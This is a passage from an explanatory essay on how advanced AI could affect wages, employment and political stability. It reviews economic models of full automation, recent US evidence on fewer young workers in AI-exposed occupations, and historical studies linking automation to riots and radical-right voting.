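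People could still do some kinds of work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy, logistics and science are likely examples, and AI would take on all bottleneck work. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing even if the amount of it stays fixed. Hospitality, crafts and live performance might be supplementary, and automating them may not be worth the computing power. That could preserve familiar jobs but not high pay, because if musicians charged more than it would cost to reproduce their work with AI, automating it would become worthwhile.

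Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. The new economy must pay them at least as much on average, because they could otherwise leave and produce for one another in the old way. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider this much less certain in *Discussion*, a response to the chapter. The argument compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose some of that benefit. A community that left would also need land and energy, as Restrepo acknowledges. And the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

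### Does scarce computing protect workers?

Many economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can be worthwhile even for someone who is worse at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives an example. With one unit of computing power, AI could create $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor creates $200 an hour. If computing power is limited, it should go to engineering, and the human should work as the doctor.

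In Restrepo's terms, AI needs a fifth of a unit of computing power to match the human doctor's hour. That fifth is worth $400 in engineering but would provide an appointment worth only $200, so the doctor keeps the job. If the economy builds so much computing power that another unit adds only $500 in engineering, matching the doctor costs $100, and the doctor can't charge much more than that. The doctor still has work because of comparative advantage, but the price of computing limits the doctor's pay.

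Smith argues that that price will keep rising, because a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for AI. In Restrepo's model it settles at a constant level, because growing computing power spreads across all essential work. Restrepo's argument is stronger, since Smith does not show why demand would grow faster than supply. But Restrepo's extension of the model, in which AI also does science, gives Smith's conclusion some support. Its equations imply that wages would rise as knowledge grew, though more slowly than total income.

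Restrepo also explains why people and AI would not simply specialise in different essential jobs. The amount of work AI can do would keep expanding while the amount people can do stayed fixed, and the shortage of human labour would hold back growth. AI would therefore take on the human jobs as well.

Amodei gives a more practical objection. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile. A customer who saves a few cents by hiring the $2 tutor would lose more than that arranging the lesson and checking that it went well.

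Smith argues that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but cities had better uses for the land and labour that horses needed. People need energy and land, and AI's owners might similarly outbid them for both. Smith therefore recommends laws that limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

Growth in computing power might also slow by itself. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. They also cite research on machine vision which found that people would remain cheaper than machines for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate that improvements in language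 model algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to 22,000 times more computing power. Scarce computing may therefore delay the fall in pay without preventing it.

### Human contact, legal limits and physical work

Customers may want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. If households always spent a tenth of their income on services that only people could provide, labour's share of income would never fall much below a tenth. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch. He suggests that an AI therapist that was always available and as skilled as the world's best would win over most patients.

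Amodei is less sure about human contact than about the other objections, but he doubts that jobs based on it could employ nearly everyone. He says many people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'. An anecdote about his own company's product is weak evidence, but experiments could test whether people will accept AI in place of human contact.

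*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 Americans. Some participants, including professionals in creative industries, designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. AI also designed games by itself. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the games people designed. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, by a smaller margin.

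Telling buyers who designed each game made no measurable difference to the premium on the AI's games. Across the studies, that premium was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. This is good evidence against relying on a taste for human-made goods, at least cheap digital ones. It is much weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where the customer meets the worker.

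*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) makes the same distinction between work that customers value because a person is present and work they value because a person produced it. It warns that scarcity could raise the price of care work without raising pay for the women, migrants and low-income workers who do much of it.

Law and custom could reserve other jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs "nostalgic" if society keeps them for people after machines can do them, as it might with priests, judges and lawmakers. In their 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would leave automation alone for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had, so pressure to drop the rules would build.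 They also say that keeping human judges might become hard to justify if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

Amodei expects physical work to offer only a short reprieve. Machines already do much of it, and he thinks powerful AI will speed up the design of robots and then control them. Restrepo's wage limit also applies to physical work, with the cost of energy and machinery added to the cost of computing. If a robot plumber cost $40 an hour to buy, run and repair, a human plumber could charge up to about $40. Plumbers are therefore much better protected than tutors, for as long as robots with capable hands remain expensive. But displaced office workers who retrained as plumbers could push pay below $40 before any robot plumber was available.

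### What depends on full generality

Labour's share of income falls towards zero only if computing power keeps growing relative to the workforce and AI can do all work, or so much of it that no human service permanently keeps a steady share of people's spending. A wage limit that nobody can escape by changing jobs requires the same conditions.

Thompson and colleagues show that the economy could keep growing without human labor even if AI could not do every kind of work. AI would only need to automate enough tasks for output to keep growing, which would leave sport and perhaps much else to people. Growth could then continue even if many people had no well-paid work.

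Wages can also fall when AI can't do every kind of work. In the table, pay returned to its starting point while people still had a fifth of the tasks to themselves. Even if people get some of the new jobs, wages fall if AI takes over old work faster than investment and new work can make up for the loss. The $2 limit on tutoring depends only on AI being able to tutor, though tutors with a better alternative could avoid the limit by switching to it.

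### Gradual or sudden job loss

An industry could also lose its human jobs suddenly even if AI can't do everything. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows this with a model of competing firms. In the model, a firm's workers can be people, AI agents or both, and its output depends on how competent they are at individual tasks and how well they coordinate.

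In their example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers have the opposite scores. On a measure that penalises weak skills, each scores 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both scores 5. An AI that scores 3 for each skill outperforms every individual but not the team. People can therefore keep their jobs after AI has overtaken the average worker, but their pay may fall. When AI only matches the average person in the model, all 14 workers stay employed, but the coders' and writers' wages fall by 30 per cent.

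Jobs disappear gradually when people and AI work in the same firm, but suddenly when firms staffed by people compete with firms staffed only by AI. In one simulation of a shared firm, the firm steadily reduces its human specialists to none as the AI's skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In a simulation of competing firms, the AI agents get better at working together while their individual skills stay the same. All 12 human specialists keep their jobs until the AI-only firms become cheaper, and then all 12 lose their jobs at once.

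Jobs could disappear suddenly if an AI-only firm undercuts the lowest price a human firm can charge. Suppose a human firm cannot produce a report for less than $100, because its staff would leave if it paid them less. An AI-only firm charging $105 would not threaten those jobs, but at $95 it could take the whole market. Employment would not fall until then, though wages might fall earlier as the human firm cut its prices. Amodei similarly expects that if established companies are slow to adopt AI, new firms that need far fewer workers will take their customers.

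Restrepo identifies a different cause of sudden change, which is a breakthrough in how to automate a task. If computing power is the main constraint, AI takes over tasks one by one as it becomes cheap enough to do them, and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can let AI take it over at once. When AI takes over the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay drops immediately to the cost of the computing that replaces them. Thompson and colleagues expect limited computing power to hold back the automation of some tasks and a lack of technical knowledge to hold back others.

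For now, weak coordination limits AI-only firms. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. They also cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. These figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, and the simulations are scenarios, not forecasts. But if the model is right, tests of how well a single AI does a task could miss the improvement that lets AI-only firms undercut human ones.

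## What has happened to jobs and hiring so far?

The United States has not yet had a wave of job losses from AI, gradual or sudden. Unemployment fell by a tenth of a percentage point in November 2026, to 4.0 per cent, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they created, when analysts had expected a net gain of about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent.

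Carl Weinberg, of the research firm High Frequency Economics, called the report strong, because an economy can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. But a low unemployment rate doesn't show that jobs are plentiful, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. A single month's payroll figure is a poor guide too. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) charts monthly changes during 2026 that ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March.

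Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their post. Goldman's count is equal to less than 3 per cent of that total.

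Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model, the bank estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs. But companies may also exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, since, as Brookings points out, a chief executive would rather blame AI than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. The announcements vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October.

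AI has also created work, mostly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in the rest of the industry. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished. They are also very different from marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, where Goldman finds that AI is holding back employment.

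### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so they see no widespread job loss.

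Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on formal, textbook knowledge. In occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced staff.

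Researchers using government data find the same pattern. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households. They had three AI models score every occupation's exposure to AI at four stages, from before chatbots to the agents of 2026, then compared occupations whose exposure had risen by different amounts. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the same survey to measure how often young people start new jobs. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper on the Census Bureau's website, groups workers by industry and state.

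| Data | Age group | What the researchers compared | Result in more exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | 22–25 | Employment in June 2026 against what it would have been if exposed occupations had kept pace | 19% lower |
| Household survey, number of workers | Under 30 | Change from early 2023 to early 2026, for each extra 12 points of exposure | 8% lower |
| Household survey, new jobs | 22–25 | Monthly rate of starting a job, after ChatGPT against 2022 | 14% lower |
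| Census Bureau working paper | Early career | Employment over the ten quarters after ChatGPT | 12% lower |

The percentages measure different things, so they should differ. Massenkoff and McCrory's estimate is barely statistically significant, but they found no such drop among workers over 25.

Dominski and colleagues differ from most public discussion about which young people are losing out. In their data, the number of young workers without a college degree fell by about 10 per cent for each 12 points of exposure. The estimated fall for young graduates is about 3 per cent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the decline among the under-30s, while computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose most, account for 2 per cent. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose by about 4.5 per cent,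 so the workforce in those occupations became older and better educated.

About two-fifths of Dominski and colleagues' estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. Part of the gap therefore reflects demand for care and other in-person work, which would probably have grown even without AI.

### Why other studies find little or nothing

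In 2025 Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in highly exposed occupations than in others, and Brookings reports that the result mostly held when they changed the exposure measure. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers. These findings are compatible with falling youth employment because the household survey classifies people without jobs by their last occupation.

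Suppose a call centre usually hires 20 school-leavers a year to replace 20 people who leave, and then stops hiring. A year later it has 20 fewer young workers but has dismissed nobody. The school-leavers it would have hired have no previous occupation, so they can't be counted in the survey as unemployed customer service workers. Those who found bar work or went to college are not unemployed.

Studies that combine all ages can also miss the decline. People under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in exposed occupations, so an 8 per cent fall in their number lowers the total by only about 2 per cent. Dominski and colleagues estimate a fall of about that size for all workers, but it is too small for their survey to distinguish from no change.

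ADP's records cover enough people to track 23-year-olds in a single group of occupations, but its clients are not a random sample of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample includes only firms present throughout the period, has few firms with under ten employees, and over-represents occupations exposed to AI. The household survey represents the whole country but includes few people in any one occupation and age group. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

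A more serious objection is that the decline in hiring began before ChatGPT. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but the fall started earlier in 2022. They argue that the timing fits rising interest rates better than language models, and Morgan Frank and co-authors reached a similar result. Technology firms had also expanded rapidly during the pandemic and began to contract in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared.

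Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also found that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, so the later decline was more than the end of a hiring boom. Interest rates could have started the fall in postings and AI could have prolonged it. The timing evidence is a good reason not to attribute all of the decline to AI, but it can't explain why the gap was still growing nearly four years later.

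Remote work is another possible cause, because it makes beginners more expensive to train. Natalia Emanuel and co-authors attribute about two-thirds of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to it. Dominski and colleagues' estimate for the under-30s hardly changed when they controlled for the growth of remote work in each occupation since 2023. When they also controlled for how common remote work already was, the decline shrank from 8 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent, and some estimates were no longer statistically significant.

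Sources disagree about how new graduates are faring. SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6 per cent in early 2026 and calls their job market the hardest in years. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, whose study Dominski and colleagues cite, found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates up to the summer of 2026.

Results also depend on the exposure measure. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank low on how much people use AI now but high on how much AI could do. The choice of measure seems to matter less for young workers, though. Dominski and colleagues found slightly larger declines when they replaced their own scores with two measures that other researchers had published by 2023.

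The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found shrinks when they control for each occupation's education level. Perhaps something other than AI hurt educated office work after 2022. Or AI could do more harm in educated occupations because language models are good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education would hide some of AI's effect.

Evidence from the Nordic countries is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the whole American pattern. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's 2025 study of Denmark found little effect on employment or earnings in exposed occupations. Dominski and colleagues cite three later studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect on young workers. If language models alone had caused the American gap, a similar gap should appear in other rich countries whose employers use them. Nordic employers may use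 AI differently or adjust more slowly, so the comparison isn't decisive.

American employers are hiring fewer beginners for office jobs exposed to AI, especially in customer service. AI is probably one of the reasons, but nobody has established how much of the decline is due to it.

### Where people went instead

If AI were already closing off the usual ways to adjust, people who lost jobs exposed to it would have more trouble than others finding new ones. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. Of those from sales and office occupations, 69 per cent were working again, compared with 65 to 67 per cent of those from management, factory, construction and service work. These differences are not statistically significant, so the survey gives no sign that office workers as a group found it harder to get another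 job. But sales and office occupations include shop assistants as well as clerks, and the bureau's summary doesn't show how many people changed occupation.

Among displaced workers who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent in the survey two years earlier. The earlier survey covered job losses from 2021 to 2023, and employers were competing hard for staff during part of that period. The figures aren't limited to workers displaced by AI, so the decline can't be attributed to it.

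Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei studied people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Returning to full-time work took about five weeks longer for those aged 35 and over and three weeks longer for younger people, who also held fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work.

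Mei can't tell whether AI caused any particular job loss, and the period studied is short. The effects are about as large as those Goldman found for earlier technologies in records going back to 1979. Workers displaced by those technologies had slower real earnings growth for years than other displaced workers. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over a decade as the rest. So far, people leaving jobs exposed to AI have had similar problems, and older workers have again done worst.

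Young people who never got an exposed job are harder to track. Dominski and colleagues linked consecutive monthly interviews with the same people and found that fewer under-30s were entering exposed occupations from unemployment or outside the labour force. The number moving in from other occupations had not changed, and those already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave. The sample is small and the estimates imprecise, but they suggest that exposed occupations are harder to enter for people without a job than for those who have one.

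Some of these young workers probably found other work. In ADP's records, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds about 2 per cent below its level in November 2022. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent among people aged 35 to 40. This somewhat resembles what happened when telephone companies stopped hiring operators and young women became secretaries and waitresses instead, but the recovery has been less complete. None of these studies tracks which jobs people took instead of exposed ones, or compares the pay. Massenkoff and McCrory note that some young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to study.

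Students appear to be adjusting before they enter the labour market. Goldman found that they are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to faster-growing occupations that are less exposed to AI. Changing direction is easiest at this stage, but a student who picks a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, when AI may have reached more occupations.

Freelancers show how people react to falling demand when they have no employer to shield them from it. *Who Is AI Replacing?* compares job posts on a large freelancing platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months of the release, posts for writing and coding work fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work, and competition for the remaining jobs increased.

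Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, found that freelancers then bid for fewer jobs and changed the mix of jobs they bid for. A later version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, adds that the more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and towards higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to cut back on bids, change field or move to higher-value contracts because, like the specialists in Koca's simulation, they lose more by changing.

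These results show that people quickly try to move, but not whether they benefited, because the data cover bids rather than earnings. They also give a small example of the problem that Fan models. Demand fell for both writing and coding, so a writer who turned to coding would have been moving into another shrinking market.

### What the calm totals can miss

Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that their comparison could detect an extra rise in unemployment of at least about 1 percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers. That group has roughly 40 million people, so about 400,000 more of them would have to be unemployed for the effect to show up. The layoffs Goldman counted would be too few to detect, even if everyone laid off had come from an exposed occupation and was still unemployed.

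In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, American unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Massenkoff and McCrory would have detected a similar doubling, from 3 to 6 per cent, among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI if other workers' rate had stayed the same. The data therefore rule out a white-collar recession caused by AI up to early 2026, but not the early stages of one.

The statistics also reflect the AI that employers had already put to use. According to Goldman's reading of a Census Bureau survey, 25 per cent of American workplaces used AI in late 2026. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of AI agents at work to January 2026, only six months before their data end. They estimate a decline among young workers of 3 to 5 per cent in comparisons ending in 2025 and about 8 per cent in those ending in 2026. The decline grew as agents spread, but two quarters of data are too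 few to tell whether agents caused the change.

Brookings reports that the mix of occupations has changed over the past three years about as quickly as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, with no acceleration since ChatGPT. This counts against the premise that AI is already outpacing workers' movement between occupations. It is better evidence than low unemployment, which can also result from people leaving the labour force. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because forecasts of rapid displacement are based on abilities that AI has only recently acquired or has yet to acquire.

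The people who lost jobs exposed to AI between 2023 and 2026 were few enough for other employers to hire most of them. Their experience also doesn't show whether workers could still move to other work if several large office occupations cut jobs at the same time.

Amodei's 2025 forecast will be easier to test. He said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Chicago Booth Review compares this forecast with a long history of similar warnings. Reaching even 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans than in November 2026. Each year without a large rise in unemployment leaves less time for that to happen before 2030.

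### What economists expect

Official projections imply a gradual change. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment forecasts for the decade to 2034, published in 2025, with how much of each occupation's work Claude already does, which they call coverage. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of coverage. For computer programmers, with 75 per cent coverage, that implies about 4.5 points less growth over ten years than for an occupation where Claude does almost none of the work.

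*Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes a working paper from around the start of April 2026 that surveyed economists about the next five and 25 years. Most expected economic growth to speed up somewhat but stay close to historical patterns. If AI improved rapidly, which they thought unlikely but plausible, they expected much faster growth, greater inequality and the loss of millions of jobs.

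People working in the AI industry gave broadly similar answers. People who are alarmed about AI and those who are more patient may therefore disagree less about what very capable AI would do to jobs than about how soon it will arrive. So the pace of AI progress since April matters, and the acceleration METR measured in November makes the rapid scenario look more likely than it did when the economists answered.

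Near-term forecasts are less severe. In April the Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI would reshape more than half of American jobs within two to three years but replace far fewer. Goldman expects hiring and firing to stay low throughout 2027 and AI to displace more workers in the years after, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

Low hiring would be hardest on people trying to enter the labour market, who have already borne most of the measured decline. People who lose their jobs would also find it harder to get new ones, even if layoffs stayed rare. American unemployment insurance excludes many new graduates, so those who can't find a first job may have no public income support.

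## Does losing ways to adjust threaten political stability?

People who can't find comparable work can still vote against a government, protest or riot. There is good evidence that voters hurt by machines and imports move towards radical parties, much less that displacement causes violence, and less still that it brings down democracies. If displacement is dangerous because workers have lost ways to adjust, the reaction should be stronger where other jobs are scarce. The most direct test of this is a study of English farm labourers.

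### Threshing machines and riots

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest, known as the Swing riots, grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

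Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located the machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and farm surveys of the period. Across the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of those with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would distort that comparison. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on clay had fewer machines and, in 1830–32, fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That estimate is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots and newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked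 machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. If advertisements caught one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would be about 0.7 riots for each actual machine.

Caprettini and Voth also split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half. Labourers near a growing town could leave for a job there, while those farther away had fewer alternatives. This fits the argument that losing ways to adjust threatens stability, but Caprettini and Voth call the result suggestive. The soil method does not work well on half the sample, so they relied on simple correlations, and parishes near towns may have differed in other ways.

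The riots were also unusual. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most counties, and the machines created almost no skilled jobs, since women and boys could run them. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with telephone operators and secretaries, who were a small part of the workforce and whose jobs disappeared more gradually. They say unrest over technological unemployment has been rare so far. AI would be more like the threshing machine if it took over the main work of a large group within a few years.

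### Robots, imports and votes

Modern studies mostly measure votes. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections across 3,108 American counties. They estimated local exposure to robots from each area's mix of industries and the number of robots those industries added nationally between 2011 and 2015. In their preferred estimate, each extra robot per thousand workers added 1.3 percentage points to the Republican gain between the two elections. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure therefore moved about 0.9 points further towards Donald Trump than one at the 25th.

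The link between robots and votes is fairly convincing, but the claim that robots decided the 2016 presidential election is not. Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had grown 95 per cent less. But in that calculation she wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 per cent of the vote, or roughly 600 ballots. If exposure had grown 75 per cent less, Trump would still have won. He would also have won under their lowest estimate of the effect, 0.5 points per robot.

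Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in Europe. They wanted to include people whom robots had harmed indirectly, such as a shop assistant who might once have found a factory job. They therefore estimated which jobs people of each voter's age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was installing robots.

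People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to the three researchers' university, Bocconi. Average support for these parties was only about 5 per cent. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied unusually widely between people, the gap was as much as 6.5 points. Exposure also raised support for the radical left, but only a third as much, according to The World's *The Italian job* (2022). More exposed people were less satisfied with the government and with democracy. This dissatisfaction matters more for stability than their choice of party.

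In Dolan's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (2022), Stanig warns against treating economic distress as the main explanation for support for the radical right. The effect of exposure to automation remained when the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing social status, so it does not simply reflect those attitudes. But the attitudes and automation interact, and their contributions are hard to separate.

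Import competition produced a similar reaction. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports, the same shock that eliminated so many jobs in factory towns. Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican rose 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed districts. The Republican share of the vote barely changed overall, but the party seems to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the result.

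Donations from left-leaning donors grew by about 35 per cent more in exposed districts than elsewhere, and those from right-leaning donors by about 23 per cent more, while donations from moderates showed no clear change. Conservative Republicans made most of the electoral gains, largely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Exposed areas that were mostly white became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where white people were a minority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

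Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive, and several of these estimates are only marginally significant. The Republican gains in Congress did not appear until 2010, when most of the import surge was over. If AI had a similar effect, the change in voting could come years after the job losses.

None of the three voting studies tests whether people reacted more strongly where other jobs were scarce. Frey and colleagues argue from history that they did. Telephone operators, dockworkers and railway telegraphers lost work to machines in the twentieth century without much unrest. Frey and colleagues attribute this to expanding factories and rising education, which let most workers move to better-paid jobs. The argument is plausible, but many other things also favoured calm in those decades.

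### Who reacts, and whom they blame

Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, reviewed dozens of studies of this kind. They consider it well established that people who lose from new technology turn away from mainstream parties, most often towards the populist right. But they do not think technological change must produce a large political backlash, because so far the winners have outnumbered the losers.

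Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, studied those winners in the United Kingdom. Skilled workers got modest, steady pay rises when their industries invested in computing, and became more likely to vote for the governing party. In German regions that adopted more robots, Schöll and Kurer found that growth in services and professional work more than replaced the lost factory jobs. The mix of voters there may have shifted towards newer left-wing parties. But these regional totals may hide losses among the people whose jobs disappeared.

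In surveys that followed the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, routine workers whose jobs were threatened were especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended to stop voting. A political reaction to AI could therefore begin before many people lose their jobs, and mass unemployment might lead some people to withdraw from politics instead of rebelling.

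Voters also tend to blame job losses on trade and immigration, which populist parties campaign against, though economists generally think technology has done more to eliminate middle-income jobs. Gallego and Kurer suggest this is because foreigners are easier to resent than machines, politicians can promise tariffs and border controls, and technology spreads too gradually to attract attention. In one experiment they cite, people who heard about workers losing jobs to technology became more supportive of import restrictions.

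This tendency could lead governments to adopt policies that do nothing for displaced workers. AI may be easier to blame than industrial robots, because a few famous companies make it and it is spreading faster. But an employer can blame a weak economy for a hiring freeze, and a school-leaver who never gets an interview may not know software was the reason.

### Whether benefits soften the reaction

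Governments might prevent a backlash by compensating workers who lose out, but Gallego and Kurer found only one careful comparison of countries that tests this. In 2019 the political scientist Jane Gingrich found that workers in routine jobs highly exposed to automation were no less likely to vote for populist parties in countries with generous early retirement, more spending on public services or stronger job protection.

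The comparison of countries is discouraging, but it can't show what would happen if one country changed its benefits. British evidence suggests that benefit cuts affect party support. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found in 2019 that support for the anti-EU UK Independence Party rose most among people and places that lost most from benefit cuts after 2010. People may react more strongly to losing help they expected than to receiving help they consider normal.

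The Swing riots provide some older evidence. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on common land, which gave them income that did not depend on a farmer hiring them, but landowners had since enclosed much of that land for private use. The link between threshing machines and riots was much weaker where less land had been enclosed, though this is also a simple correlation. England's tax-funded poor relief did not prevent the riots, but Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to measure whether it reduced them. On an LSE blog, they suggest that societies consider welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing the technology.

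Benefits may relieve desperation without removing the resentment that changes how people vote. Gallego and Kurer describe research in which people who lose status at work turn to other sources of pride, such as their nationality. An early pension replaces some of a factory worker's income, but not their standing in the town. If this is right, paying people who lose their jobs to AI would do more to prevent hardship than to win their votes.

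### Discontented graduates and the breakdown of order

Farm labourers in 1830 could not vote. The workers most exposed to AI are better paid and better educated than average, and many live in cities. People like them vote more often than others and are more likely to give money to campaigns or know a legislator. If they lost work, they would probably use elections, lawsuits and professional associations before turning to violence. Their savings would also give them more time to adjust. The exposed clerical workers with few savings are mostly women, and Gallego and Kurer note that researchers know little about how women react politically to automation.

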